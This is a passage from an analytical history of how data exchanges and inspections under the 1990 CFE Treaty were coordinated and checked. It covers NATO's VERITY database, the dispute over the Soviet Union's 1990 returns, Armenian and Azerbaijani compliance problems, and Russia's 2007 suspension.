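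The committee had no power to decide that a state had broken the treaty. In its 1991 answers to the Senate, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the US government wrote that "only nations can make judgments about verification". If Turkey thought a Soviet regiment's figures were false and Portugal did not, the committee could arrange for another ally to visit the regiment, but it could not settle the disagreement by a vote.

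NATO kept the results of its members' inspections in a database called VERITY. This is presumably the CFE database for all the allies that Koulik and Kokoski describe as nearly complete in March 1991. The shared database mattered most to the smaller allies. An ally that made only five inspections could check many more entries in the eastern returns against what other allies had counted.

The allies also used the committee to agree on what the treaty's terms meant. In December 2007 its experts were still working on a paper defining an "inspection site". The United States objected to a Romanian draft because it implied that the host's diagram determined the site's boundary, whereas the treaty required the diagram to follow the real boundary. The experts went back to the earlier wording, according to the US Mission to NATO's *RFG and Readout of VCC and VCC Experts Meeting* (2007), a leaked diplomatic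 cable.

### Sharing out the inspections

The treaty fixed how many inspections each state had to accept but left each group to decide which of its members would carry them out. NATO began with a formula that gave each ally a share of the inspections available in the east equal to its share of the inspections that all the allies had to accept.

According to the February 1991 figures, Germany had 470 of NATO's 1,899 objects of verification, or 25 per cent. The formula would have given Germany about 62 of the 251 inspections that NATO planned for the first 120 days, and Luxembourg, which had two objects, about a quarter of an inspection.

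The United States accounted for 8 per cent of the inspections that NATO had to accept, so the formula would have given it about 20 inspections. It asked for more, arguing that it contributed more to the alliance than its number of units in Europe suggested and that it had the experience, money and transport to make many inspections. The European allies wanted their share too. The Federation of American Scientists describes a heated debate, which ended with 45 inspections for the United States, or about 18 per cent of the total. Some allies with few units did not want to pay for inspection teams, so they gave their inspections to the Americans on condition that their officers could join the American teams.

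The committee's staff then assigned each ally a country and a block of three days, and the ally chose the unit to inspect. Most countries did not have to admit more than two inspection teams at a time, so 120 days gave 80 three-day slots per country. Without a schedule, too many teams would have arrived at once, especially in Russia, which more allies wanted to visit than any other eastern state. Because each ally chose its own units, the common plan also did not reveal its targets. Koulik and Kokoski had reported in 1991 that many allies were unwilling to submit detailed schedules because of security concerns.

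By the end of 2007, the allies had far fewer inspections to share. For the eastern states other than Russia, the committee's chair proposed giving every ally one inspection and dividing another eight among nine of the larger allies. Since this left one of the nine without an extra inspection, the allies dropped Romania, by then a NATO member, from the list. They then bid for extra inspections in the flank zone and for three "paid" inspections in Ukraine, which presumably went beyond Ukraine's quota. The United States received one inspection in Azerbaijan, two in Ukraine, and several provisional ones in Russia based on the previous year's data.

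### Dividing the eastern group's entitlements

The Warsaw Pact made its main joint decision about the treaty on 3 November 1990, two weeks before signature, when its foreign ministers divided the group's ceilings in a legally binding agreement. NATO's division was only an agreement in principle. The table, from figures reproduced by Koulik and Kokoski, shows the most that each eastern state could hold once reductions were complete.

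| State | Battle tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Combat aircraft | Attack helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 13,150 | 20,000 | 13,175 | 5,150 | 1,500 |
| Poland | 1,730 | 2,150 | 1,610 | 460 | 130 |
| Bulgaria | 1,475 | 2,000 | 1,750 | 235 | 67 |
| Czechoslovakia | 1,435 | 2,050 | 1,150 | 345 | 75 |
| Romania | 1,375 | 2,100 | 1,475 | 430 | 120 |
| Hungary | 835 | 1,700 | 840 | 180 | 108 |
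| Total | 20,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 6,800 | 2,000 |

Other governments needed these shares to judge any single return. The ceiling of 20,000 tanks covered six states together, so they could tell whether 1,600 Hungarian tanks were too many only by checking Hungary's own maximum of 835.

The Soviet row no longer applied after the Soviet Union broke up. At Tashkent in May 1992, eight successor states divided its entitlements among themselves, along with the duty to destroy the surplus. Other governments could add up the successors' notified reductions and compare the sum with the Soviet total. The Soviet Union had declared 20,725 tanks and could keep 13,150, so it had to dispose of 7,575. If the eight successors had notified only 7,000 reductions, the other members could have asked who would dispose of the remaining 575.

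*Conventional Arms Control* (1993), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that some states might not be fully complying with the treaty because they had not settled how to account for all of the Soviet Union's obligations.

The total holdings matched more closely. In November 1990 the Soviet Union declared 72,645 items across the five categories. In July 1992, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the successor states held 71,080, about 2 per cent fewer. This is weak evidence that each new return was right, since equipment had entered and left the area in the 20 months between, and one state's error could have cancelled out another's.

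Some of the new states had little capacity to check other states' figures. FAS's *Final Preparations* describes Russia, Belarus and Ukraine as the only Soviet successor states with experienced inspectors. Georgia, Moldova, Armenia, Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan had little or no experience of arms control treaties, and many of the new states were involved in wars. Elsewhere in the east, Poland had an agency with 85 authorised posts, and Hungary had a small section in its armed forces. By comparison, each German inspection team specialised in the forces of one state or group of states, so the same people could follow a country's returns from year to year.

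Eastern governments that could inspect were often as interested in their neighbours as in NATO, and they used their right to make up to five inspection visits a year to another member of their own group.

### Opening the system to the eastern states

Early in 1991 Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Poland asked for an arrangement for all members to share inspection results. The Western governments were wary and said any cooperation would be ad hoc, according to Koulik and Kokoski.

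The NATO allies changed their minds partly because the eastern states were using up inspections that NATO wanted. In January 1993 the Verification Coordinating Committee called a meeting of all the treaty's members and offered the eastern states places on NATO's teams if they would stop leading inspections of one another. The treaty already permitted mixed teams, because an inspector could be a national of any member state. The eastern states would get to see their neighbours' forces without paying for a mission, and NATO would keep more of the quota. The allies also agreed to share VERITY's data on the destruction of surplus equipment.

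The first mixed team, an Italian-led group with officers from Poland, Hungary and Azerbaijan, inspected a Romanian site on 16 March 1993, according to FAS's *Multinational Teams*. By November 1993, NATO had counted more than 60 joint inspections, including visits to watch equipment being destroyed. In September 1994, NATO put the number at almost 200 in 18 months. That month, two Russian colonels joined an American team that inspected a Romanian battalion at Oradea.

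The eastern states accepted the places but went on inspecting one another. In the autumn of 1993 an American-led team arrived at Trencin in Slovakia to confirm the destruction of 50 armoured personnel carriers. It learned that a Hungarian team had confirmed 44 of them nine days earlier. The American-led team had no definite proof of its own that those 44 had been destroyed, so NATO had only the Hungarian count to rely on. NATO's teams had met the same problem before, and the inspected states had usually scrapped the remains by the time the teams arrived, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

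NATO therefore began sending its own officers with eastern teams. The United States held back because it feared encouraging more of these inspections, but in May 1994 it changed its policy, and an American major joined a Bulgarian inspection of Romanian forces.

Until June 1994, the VERITY database contained only the Western group's inspections. Most of the treaty's members then agreed to record their own inspections in it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they also agreed that year to share their annual returns through the database, which came to hold the national figures of almost all the members. A Polish officer could then, in principle, compare a Ukrainian regiment's entry with a Dutch team's count there, without Poland sending its own inspectors.

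Published inspection totals differ. NATO (2003) counted over 3,500 since 1992, well below the IFSH estimate of about 5,700 by 1999, perhaps because NATO left out visits to destruction sites.

In 1993 NATO opened its training courses for inspectors to the eastern states, and its annual seminars brought together the heads of the verification agencies. Common training made reports easier to compare, because a Romanian and a Norwegian trained in the same counting rules were more likely to classify a vehicle the same way. The Bundeswehr Verification Center's *International Course Schedule 2026* still listed an inspection course based on the CFE Treaty for March 2026, more than two years after the NATO members suspended their participation.

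### What a return could be compared with

The force totals that NATO and the Warsaw Pact published in late 1988 and early 1989 differed widely, mostly because the alliances used different counting rules. NATO counted artillery pieces of 100 millimetres and above, while the Warsaw Pact counted guns from 75 millimetres and mortars from 50. In April 1990, after agreeing on a definition, the negotiators informally exchanged artillery figures, and nobody reported a discrepancy with the data that other states held.

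The treaty's shared definitions let a government compare a return with several other sources. Public records document some of these comparisons. For others, they show only that a government had the figures to make them.

| A state's return compared with | What the comparison could reveal | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Its previous return and the yearly summaries | Tanks that appeared or vanished without explanation | The data permitted it |
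| Its change notifications | A missing or wrong notice | GAO found incorrect notifications in 1993 |
| What a host state knew of foreign forces | Undeclared stationed equipment | The data permitted it, but only for the host |
| The return of a state that supplied or bought equipment | An unreported transfer | The data permitted it |
| Inspection reports | A false or outdated entry for a unit | Documented from 1992 |
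| Satellite images and other intelligence | Undeclared equipment or sites | Documented from 1990 |

#### Last year's return

The yearly summaries of equipment entering and leaving service or the treaty area allow a simple stock check. If a state declared 1,200 tanks last year, that figure plus the tanks that entered and minus those that left should match this year's declaration.

| Entry | Tanks |
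|---|---|
| Declared last year | 1,200 |
| Entered service | + 60 |
| Removed from service | − 100 |
| Entered the area | + 40 |
| Left the area | − 25 |
| Expected this year | 1,175 |
| Declared this year | 1,190 |
| Left to explain | 15 |

The calculation assumes that no tank is counted in two flows, but the two summaries record different things and can overlap. If the state retired 15 tanks and shipped the same 15 out of the area, they may appear among both the 100 and the 25. In that case only 110 different tanks have gone, the expected total is 1,190, and the gap disappears. If instead ten tanks bought abroad appear among both the 60 and the 40 arrivals, the expected total falls to 1,165 and the gap grows to 25.

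The gap may have another innocent explanation. If 15 of the 100 tanks went from the army to the border guards, they left service but still count against the state's limit, and a separate notice should confirm the transfer. Timing can also cause a small gap, because the summaries arrive on 15 December while the return gives holdings as of 1 January.

A careful analyst would therefore check the unit entries before questioning the state. The record numbers show which units grew, and if one depot has gained exactly 15 tanks, the analyst can ask about that depot. The analyst would also check each type separately, since the summaries list types. A state could declare exactly the expected 1,175 tanks and still have 20 more T-72s and 20 fewer T-55s than its own summaries imply.

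Such a check would have been useful for Ukraine's artillery. Its published total rose from 3,591 pieces in July 1992 to 3,727 in November 1995, while Ukraine's holdings fell in every other category. Either at least 136 pieces had arrived or entered service, or the first figure was too low. The totals do not show which, but governments had the summaries.

Like the arithmetic within a single return, a stock check cannot detect tanks that a state leaves out of everything.

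#### Change notifications

States could also use each return to check the notices sent during the year. Suppose one return lists 31 tanks in the 5th Tank Brigade, the state gives notice in May of an increase to 35, and the next return lists 31 again. The brigade has lost 11 per cent of its last notified holdings, so under the 1996 interpretation the state should have sent a second notice, unless the tanks left in the last few days of December.

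#### Stationed forces

American tanks in Germany appeared only in the American return, so most other members had nothing to compare the figure with. Germany, however, could compare the American entries with what its own officials knew about the bases and the trains that served them.

Host states could also learn from inspections of foreign garrisons on their territory. Under the *Protocol on Inspection*, their officers accompanied the inspectors unless the two states agreed otherwise, so they could hear the briefing and see the count. The protocol also limited the share of inspections in a country that could be of foreign units. If 30 of the 100 objects on a host's territory belonged to stationed forces, no more than 30 per cent of the inspections there could be of those forces. Calculating that share required combining entries from two or more returns.

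#### Suppliers and recipients

A sale of tanks between two members should appear in both returns. If one state removes 30 T-72s from service and sells them to another, the buyer should list 30 more T-72s. But the summaries gave only totals by type, without naming the buyer or seller. If the buyer lists only 20 more, it might be hiding ten, or the seller might have scrapped ten. An analyst could narrow this down by adding up all thirty returns, because sales between members inside the area should cancel out.

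This comparison works only if at least one of the two states reports the sale, so it would not have exposed the unreported transfers of Russian weapons to Armenia in the 1990s.

#### Inspection reports

Inspectors compared returns with the actual equipment at every visit. By November 1995, teams from all the members had made more than 2,500 inspections, and disputes had arisen in fewer than 50, or under 2 per cent. That figure is encouraging, but it leaves out discrepancies that inspectors considered explained. For example, a team might find four fewer tanks than the return listed and accept the host's explanation without recording a dispute.

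Besides counting vehicles at destruction sites, inspectors could record the serial numbers of those awaiting destruction, so that a later team could check that the same vehicles had been destroyed. They also compared vehicles with the photographs that states had exchanged for each type. In November 1993, at Trencin, an American team found that ten of 38 OT-62 personnel carriers had no turret, although the photograph showed one. The Slovak officers replied that only one version of the OT-62 had a turret. The Joint Consultative Group later approved "OT-62, without turret" as a separate entry, so the comparison led to a correction of the reference photograph rather than the holdings.

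#### Satellite images and other intelligence

Governments had compared declarations with intelligence estimates long before 1990. In June 1976, during earlier talks on troop numbers, the Warsaw Pact declared 815,000 ground troops, while NATO estimated 956,000. The two sides never resolved the difference, according to a chronology published by FAS.

The CFE returns listed individual units, and Soviet units had standard sets of equipment, so analysts could look for regiments that did not match the standard. Other governments made this kind of comparison in 1991, when they asked the Soviet Union why it had listed some divisions without any treaty-limited equipment and others without the expected regiments.

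The estimates could also be wrong. In late 1990 American intelligence put Soviet holdings well above the Soviet figures. The United States later lowered its estimates on the basis of new intelligence, which removed much of the difference before any inspector had visited a Soviet unit under the treaty.

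## Disputed and undeclared holdings

### The Soviet return of November 1990

The first exchange of returns led to the treaty's most serious dispute over figures. The Soviet data books of 18 November 1990 listed 20,694 tanks, 29,348 armoured combat vehicles, 13,828 artillery pieces, 6,445 combat aircraft and 1,330 attack helicopters in the treaty area, a total of 71,645 items. US officials soon told President George H. W. Bush that between 20,000 and 40,000 items seemed to be missing. Their breakdown was 6,000 to 11,000 tanks, 12,000 armoured vehicles, 12,000 artillery pieces and 3,000 combat aircraft, a total of at least 33,000.

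The officials were comparing the return with earlier Soviet figures and with their own estimates. Soviet diplomats answered that the equipment had left Europe and that the United States already knew this. General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, had described many of the movements at a Pentagon press conference in early October. On 13 October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had sent detailed figures to the US secretary of state, James Baker. The table shows how Soviet holdings of ground equipment in the treaty area fell.

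| Category | 1 July 1988 | 1 August 1990 | 18 November 1990 | Fall since 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 41,580 | 24,898 | 20,694 | 20,886 (50 per cent) |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 32,320 | 29,348 | 28,452 (49 per cent) |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 18,300 | 13,828 | 28,572 (67 per cent) |
| Total | 141,780 | 75,518 | 63,870 | 77,910 (55 per cent) |

A published version of this table wrongly gives the total for August 1990 as 78,518 and the fall in armoured vehicles as 27,452, which also makes the overall fall 1,000 too small.

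Most of the decline had happened by August 1990, so the Soviet explanation accounted for most of the gap. But another 11,648 items left the count in the 109 days before the exchange, more than 100 a day. At that rate, some were probably still on trains west of the Urals on 19 November, the date for which the figures had to be valid.

By January 1991, US intelligence estimated the gap at only 2,000 to 3,000 items. Later public figures were much higher. *Moscow's CFE Data Proves to Be False* (Gertz, 1991) reported in July that the estimate had fallen from 40,000 to 17,000. Additional views printed with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's treaty report (1991), apparently by Senator Jesse Helms, put the gap at about 18,000.

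The high and low figures probably measure different things. The chief American negotiator, R. James Woolsey, told the committee that the Soviet Union had failed to declare about 800 aircraft and a similar number of ground weapons. He said there was also some evidence that it had failed to destroy a further group, in the "very low thousands", or move them out of the area in time. In total, the United States had particular evidence for perhaps 3,000 to 4,000 items. The figure of 17,000 or 18,000 was presumably the difference between the return and what analysts thought was in the area.

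This larger figure was also less reliable. According to Helms, analysts had estimated the equipment at more than 900 Soviet units and sites in Europe, where most of it was in sheds, and compared that estimate with counts at depots beyond the Urals, where most equipment was in the open. The estimate could easily have been wrong by thousands of pieces because it covered the contents of hundreds of sheds.

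The acting director of central intelligence, Richard Kerr, had firmer evidence on a smaller scale. Some weapons had not reached the far side of the Urals until about a month after the signing, and others that the Soviet Union claimed to have eliminated were still in the treaty area. Gertz reported that the CIA could not tell whether the late arrivals broke the treaty, because it did not know where they had come from. Kerr thought the discrepancy could be due to deliberate deception or poor accounting.

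The Soviet Union acknowledged part of the gap in February 1991. Its corrected return listed 72,645 items, exactly 1,000 more than the original, including 100 to 200 more aircraft.

Helms wanted the United States to base the Soviet reductions on US estimates. US officials calculated from the declared figures that the Soviet Union had to dispose of 19,670 items. If it also had 18,000 undeclared items, the number would be 37,670. Helms argued that the treaty required this higher number because it did not oblige any state to accept another's declared figures and allowed every state to use its own satellites. But neither point determines how to calculate reductions, and most officials kept to the declared figures.

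The committee adopted a compromise that made the Senate's consent conditional on the United States continuing to seek clarification, and on its seeking further reductions if the president determined that any state had held more than it declared.

#### Fewer inspections

The return also gave other states fewer inspections than they had expected. In early October the Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevskiy, had told other diplomats that his country would have 1,600 objects of verification at signature. American officials had expected more than 1,900, according to the Los Angeles Times' *22 Nations Sign Pact to Slash Europe Arsenals* (1990). The corrected return listed 910.

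The first quota was 20 per cent, so the Soviet Union had to accept 182 inspections for its 910 objects of verification, rather than the 320 it would have faced with 1,600. The quota in each of the three reduction years was 10 per cent, which required 91 inspections rather than 160.

An American official told the newspaper that this was probably the biggest problem with the Soviet data. It was also difficult to challenge, because the treaty allowed a state to remove limited equipment from its support units, as the Soviet Union said it had done, so the new number could be accurate.

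### Army divisions under naval command

The Soviet data books also showed that the high command had transferred three motor rifle divisions to the naval infantry and had set up a coastal defence force with its own tanks and artillery. The Soviet Union disclosed this equipment but did not count it against its limits.

According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, a US government commentary on the eventual settlement, the first return left more than 6,000 items uncounted in this way. In February 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to count those held by DOSAAF, a paramilitary training organisation, along with the tanks and artillery of its internal security forces. The items still in dispute were these:

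| Force | Battle tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Naval total | 933 | 1,725 | 1,080 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |
| Civil defence | 0 | 18 | 0 |

These add up to 5,457 items, of which 3,738 were under naval command.

Soviet officials argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces. They also argued that the vehicles of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the country's land-based nuclear missiles, were exempt as internal security equipment. The other 21 signatories replied that the treaty listed its exemptions and that the navy was not among them. A tank based on land in the treaty area counted no matter which service owned it.

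In December 1990 Woolsey flew to Moscow, where the defence minister, Dmitriy Yazov, refused to change the figures and said that naval equipment might belong in a future treaty on naval forces. Woolsey answered that the United States would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body!" When the corrected Soviet return of 14 February 1991 still left out the naval equipment, Baker announced that Bush would not submit the treaty to the Senate. Other governments also held back, according to *Inspections and Verification*, part of the Senate committee's report.

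President Mikhail Gorbachev gave way in May. He sent Moiseyev to Washington with orders to stay until he had resolved the problem, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*. The foreign ministers settled the matter in Lisbon on 1 June, and on 14 June all 22 signatories made legally binding statements in Vienna. Germany, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia complained that the two largest powers were settling treaty matters between themselves.

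#### The settlement of June 1991

The Soviet Union kept the naval equipment but promised to dispose of the same amount elsewhere, on top of its reductions under the treaty. This came to 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, the naval totals in the table. The Soviet Union could have 13,150 tanks in the treaty area, so with 933 in naval units it could have no more than 12,217 in its other forces. If the naval units gave up 100 tanks, the army could keep 100 more.

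Of the 3,738 items, the Soviet Union could modify 753 MT-LB carriers into look-alikes, leaving 2,985 to destroy or, except for the artillery, convert to civilian use. Half of these reductions had to take place inside the treaty area. For the 933 tanks, half came to 466.5, which the Soviet negotiators agreed to round up to 467. The Soviet Union could move the rest of the items beyond the Urals if it destroyed or converted an equal number there and left enough visible evidence for other states to confirm this by satellite.

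The settlement also let the Strategic Rocket Forces keep up to 1,701 armoured personnel carriers outside the limits, but no heavier equipment. Civil defence vehicles now counted towards the limits, because the Soviet statement provided that all land-based equipment of the limited kinds counted, whichever organisation held it, unless a text specifically exempted it.

The naval units did not become objects of verification, so the quota stayed at 182. The Soviet Union promised to report their equipment in the same detail as the army's and to accept challenge inspections of the units. It could refuse such an inspection in exceptional cases, but its negotiators acknowledged that systematic refusal would break the promise of effective verification.

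The statements did not settle what the treaty itself meant. Their drafters referred to equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories" so that neither side had to concede whether the treaty limited naval tanks. The US government told the Senate that if the Soviet Union had 13,151 tanks in the area, including 933 in naval units, the United States would regard this as a breach of both the treaty and the June statement, while the Soviet Union would admit to breaching only the statement.

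The Soviet Union also made a political commitment to destroy or convert at least 14,500 of the 57,300 weapons it admitted having moved beyond the Urals. Helms suggested treating the 14,500 as rough compensation for the 18,000 that he believed the return had left out.

The settlement allowed governments to go ahead with ratification, but the successor states were slow to carry out the extra reductions. Russia and Ukraine took over the naval obligation, and by 1998 Russia had completed more than half of their combined reductions, according to Boese's *CFE Compliance Report Issued; Treaty Adaptation Talks Continue*, which summarises that year's US compliance report. American officials expected the rest to follow because the two countries had divided the Black Sea Fleet's assets in November 1997. At the end of 2010, nearly two decades after the promise, Ukraine's part was still unfulfilled, according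 to the U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011).

### Russian deliveries to Armenia

Russia sent Armenia 84 tanks, 50 armoured combat vehicles and 116 artillery pieces in shipments that the U.S. Department of State dates to between 1994 and 1996. Neither country reported them. Armenia had been at war with Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mainly Armenian enclave inside Azerbaijan, and the conflict remained unresolved.

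Armenia should have reported the equipment it received, and Russia should have reported anything it took from its forces in the treaty area. If Russia took the 84 tanks from units there, a stock check would have shown them missing unless Russia kept declaring tanks it no longer had, which an inspection might have revealed. If the tanks came from depots east of the Urals, Russia had never listed them in its returns and would not have needed to falsify any totals.

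A Russian investigation in 1997 disclosed the shipments, according to Boese. Without it, other states would have needed intelligence or a lucky inspection to discover them. In testimony printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* (1991), Paul Wolfowitz, then a senior Pentagon official, had argued that the exchange mattered most to states without intelligence capabilities like those of the United States. Azerbaijan was one of those states, and the returns omitted a delivery to the country it had most reason to watch.

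Armenia said it supported the treaty and had disposed of all its excess equipment. The United States replied that Armenia had not followed the treaty's procedures, so nobody could confirm the reductions. Azerbaijan accused Armenia of keeping undeclared weapons in Nagorno-Karabakh. The U.S. Department of State listed only "possible" unreported holdings and an "apparent" failure to report the Russian deliveries.

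The department wrote that Russia's answers to its compliance questions varied but generally deflected its concerns, and that Russia often responded with allegations against NATO members, which the department considered unsubstantiated.

The United States and its allies were still raising the matter with Armenia in 2010, when NATO members made five inspections there, but Armenia had not changed its position. The department doubted that the dispute over the deliveries could be resolved unless the conflict was settled.

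### Reductions that no successor state declared

The eight Soviet successor states had agreed to make, between them, at least as many reductions as the Soviet Union would have had to make. In 1998 the reductions they had notified were still about 2,100 items short of that total, according to Boese.

Any government could find the shortfall by adding up the notifications, but could not tell from the total which state had to make up the difference. Each state could say that its own figure was right and that another should have notified more.

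Part of the shortfall could be traced to Azerbaijan. It had acknowledged receiving weapons from Russia and Ukraine that implied at least 1,000 reductions, according to Boese, but it had never declared any reductions. If all of those were among the missing 2,100, Azerbaijan accounted for nearly half. Armenia had declared reductions, but the United States considered them too small and incomplete.

Some of the equipment was also outside any government's control. The U.S. Department of State traced much of this unaccounted-for equipment to the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict. A government cannot destroy tanks it does not control, and may not want to admit that they are on its territory. The eight states had still not met their joint obligation in 2010.

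### Azerbaijan's declared excess

Azerbaijan's own returns showed that it held more weapons than the treaty allowed. It exceeded its limits from November 1995, when they took effect, until January 2000, and again from January 2007. The table gives the excess it declared in four returns. The figures for 2008 and 2009 come from the American cable published by Scoop.

| Return valid on 1 January | Tanks over the limit | Artillery over the limit | Total |
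|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | | | 316 in all categories |
| 2008 | 99 | 64 | 163 |
| 2009 | 161 | 119 | 280 |
| 2010 | Over 160 | About 140 | Over 300 |

Azerbaijan's excess over its notified limits grew by 62 tanks and 55 artillery pieces in the year to January 2009. Other governments could see this using only its return and those limits. They did not have to reconcile definitions or estimates, as they had with the Soviet return, and Azerbaijan did not claim that the weapons were exempt.

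Azerbaijan argued that it could not carry out some of its obligations while the conflict was unresolved and foreign forces occupied part of its territory. In October 2010 Belgium, speaking for the European Union, expressed concern about arms exports to Azerbaijan, and Armenia pointed out that these had taken Azerbaijan over its limits. Azerbaijan replied that it had the right to import weapons for its defence.

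Azerbaijan probably had little reason to hide the excess. It was not pretending to comply, and publicising its new weapons may have helped deter Armenia. Inspectors, who visited the country four times in 2010, might also have exposed a false return.

Azerbaijan had stopped sending notices of 10 per cent changes, so other states had no official figures for its purchases until the next annual return. It also failed to report some objects of verification correctly, which affected the number of inspections it had to accept.

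Azerbaijan also reported some equipment late. In December 2010 it reported that it had received 11 Mi-24 attack helicopters and five Su-25 combat aircraft during 2009. It included them in its return for January 2011, except for one Su-25 that had crashed. If the delivery dates were right, the aircraft should have been in the return for January 2010, which showed the excess tanks but not the new aircraft.

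The dispute remained unresolved. Azerbaijan made some reductions over the years, but its holdings were still over the limits in 2019, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2020). Armenia, which still expressed full support for the treaty, exceeded its limit on infantry fighting vehicles that year.

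### Weapons under the wrong heading

Other American findings concerned equipment that states reported in categories not subject to the limits. In its July 1997 data, Russia excluded more than 180 armoured vehicles by describing them as ambulances, although its inspectors had objected to American ambulances in 1992. The U.S. Department of State also found that Russia had reported some infantry fighting vehicles as look-alikes and later stopped reporting them.

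Comparing successive returns could expose a reclassification of this kind, but it helped less when a state had always omitted a whole unit. According to Boese, Russia never included the equipment of its Presidential Guard Regiment in its returns. The United States maintained that the treaty covered this equipment even if the regiment was an internal security force.

Export equipment was harder to judge. Ukraine declared no items awaiting export in 1992 and more than 700 in 1997. The increase did not prove that Ukraine was evading the limits, since it might well have been trying to sell surplus Soviet weapons. American officials thought the trend needed watching but found no sign that Ukraine was using the equipment as a reserve.

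The evidence against Belarus was stronger. It declared almost 300 tanks as awaiting export in 1996, then exchanged nearly 150 of them for tanks in active units. It therefore seems to have been using the export stock as a reserve.

Belarus also held to its narrow definition of a declared site. At the treaty's 2006 review conference, Belarusian representatives said that the host state decides a site's boundaries. The United States continued to dispute this, without effect.

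### Why exposure seldom brought compliance

In 1991 governments could keep the treaty from entering into force by withholding ratification. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty and accepted a settlement on its naval equipment within seven months of the first return. Governments lost this leverage once the treaty was in force.

Other states parties could raise a disputed case in the Joint Consultative Group, but the accused state could block any finding there. They could also raise it in bilateral talks, as the United States did every year, or withdraw from the treaty. For most governments, withdrawal would have done more harm than the violation. A state that withdrew because Azerbaijan had 161 tanks too many, for example, would have lost the right to inspect Russia.

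The countries best able to apply pressure also had little at stake. In 1998 the United States found Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Russia and Ukraine out of compliance but judged the problems not "militarily significant". It did not certify the same five as compliant for 2010. It again judged the problems not militarily significant, either for itself or for NATO as a whole, although it considered Russia's refusal to implement the treaty extremely serious.

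Armenia's unreported equipment and Azerbaijan's equipment above its treaty limits may have mattered militarily to those two countries. Each had reason to want the other to comply, but neither wanted to give up weapons first. The annual figures may have made compliance harder, because Azerbaijan's declared excess gave Armenia a reason to keep what it had. The U.S. Department of State nevertheless argued for challenging every violation, so that governments would not conclude that they could ignore their obligations.

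Ukraine nearly eliminated an excess that it had reported itself. Its return for January 2008 listed 33 artillery pieces too many in active units outside the flank zone. The excess fell to nine in January 2009 and to one in January 2010. Ukraine had substantially complied with the treaty and could remove this excess by retiring a few guns or putting them into storage, without giving up anything it needed against a hostile neighbour.

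## When a state stops reporting

Russia suspended its participation in the treaty at midnight Moscow time on 12 December 2007, three days before its annual return was due. From then on it sent no returns or change notifications and neither accepted nor carried out inspections. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2007) also said that the treaty's limits on weapons no longer bound Russia, but that it had no plans for a "massive buildup" on its borders under the circumstances at the time.

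Russia announced on 14 July 2007 that it would suspend its participation in the treaty, so the other 29 members had five months to decide on a response before the suspension took effect. They could withdraw, stop sending Russia their own data, or carry on as though it were still taking part.

### Russia's reasons and NATO's answer

The ministry called the treaty a Cold War document that no longer matched European realities. It blamed NATO for blocking the adapted treaty with "farfetched requirements having nothing to do with the CFE Treaty", meaning the withdrawal of Russian forces from Georgia and Moldova. It said that Russia would resume reporting by presidential decision if the other members agreed to the following:

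- compensation for the additional forces that NATO had gained by enlarging
- a definition of restraint in stationing forces on foreign territory
- an end to the flank limits on Russian territory
- membership of the treaty for Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia, which had joined NATO in 2004
- entry into force of the adapted treaty "without artificial conditions", followed by further modernisation

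The complaint about enlargement had some basis in the treaty's limits. The Warsaw Pact's 1990 division allotted 6,850 of the eastern group's 20,000 tanks to Poland, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Hungary, whose territories were all in NATO by 2007. On paper, the alliance's members could therefore hold 26,850 tanks, against 13,150 for the former Soviet states in the treaty. Actual holdings were much lower. The 1990 treaty also had no clause for admitting new members, and the three Baltic countries were outside its area of application, so allied tanks stationed there would not have counted toward the limits.

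The adapted treaty would have dealt with much of this through national ceilings and opened membership to other states. But NATO members were still waiting for Russia to keep its promise to withdraw from Georgia and Moldova, a promise the German Federal Foreign Office calls a voluntary commitment.

Russia's argument that its troops abroad had nothing to do with the treaty was weaker, because the 1990 text already prohibited a state from stationing forces on another member's territory without that member's agreement. Still, each side had made its next step depend on the other's, and neither was likely to give way over the information exchange.

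### Suspension or breach?

The treaty let a state withdraw on 150 days' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, but it had no provision for suspension. Britain and Romania objected the day before Russia's suspension began, and the United States, Turkey, Canada and the Czech Republic followed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The United States argued that neither the treaty nor customary law justified the suspension, and that Russia's obligations therefore continued.

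Russia replied in July 2008 that a state entitled to leave a treaty for good may also stop applying it for a time, on the same grounds and by the same procedure. The weakness of this argument is that withdrawal would have ended Russia's right to the other states' data. Under suspension, Russia kept its seat in the Joint Consultative Group and went on receiving the others' returns as long as they continued to report.

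Russia had announced that the treaty would cease to operate between itself and the other members, which would have released them from reporting to Russia as well. They continued to send Russia their data because they rejected the suspension and held that the treaty still bound both sides.

### Four years of one-sided reporting

NATO decided to keep applying the treaty for the time being. On 19 December 2007, a week after Russia's suspension began, NATO's Verification Coordinating Committee met to divide up the coming year's inspections. Without a new Russian return, the allies used the previous year's list of units and number of objects of verification.

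Germany suggested leaving Russia out until it was clearer whether Russia would take part. Belgium, Canada, the Netherlands and Turkey wanted to go ahead, and Germany said its suggestion was purely practical, according to the US Mission to NATO. The United States took six inspections in Russia and an option on up to four more. All were provisional because Russia had already said it would not accept any.

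According to a cable published by Scoop, Georgia, Moldova, Ukraine and the treaty's NATO members still gave their returns to every treaty member, including Russia, in December 2008. By the end of 2010, Russia had missed four December exchanges.

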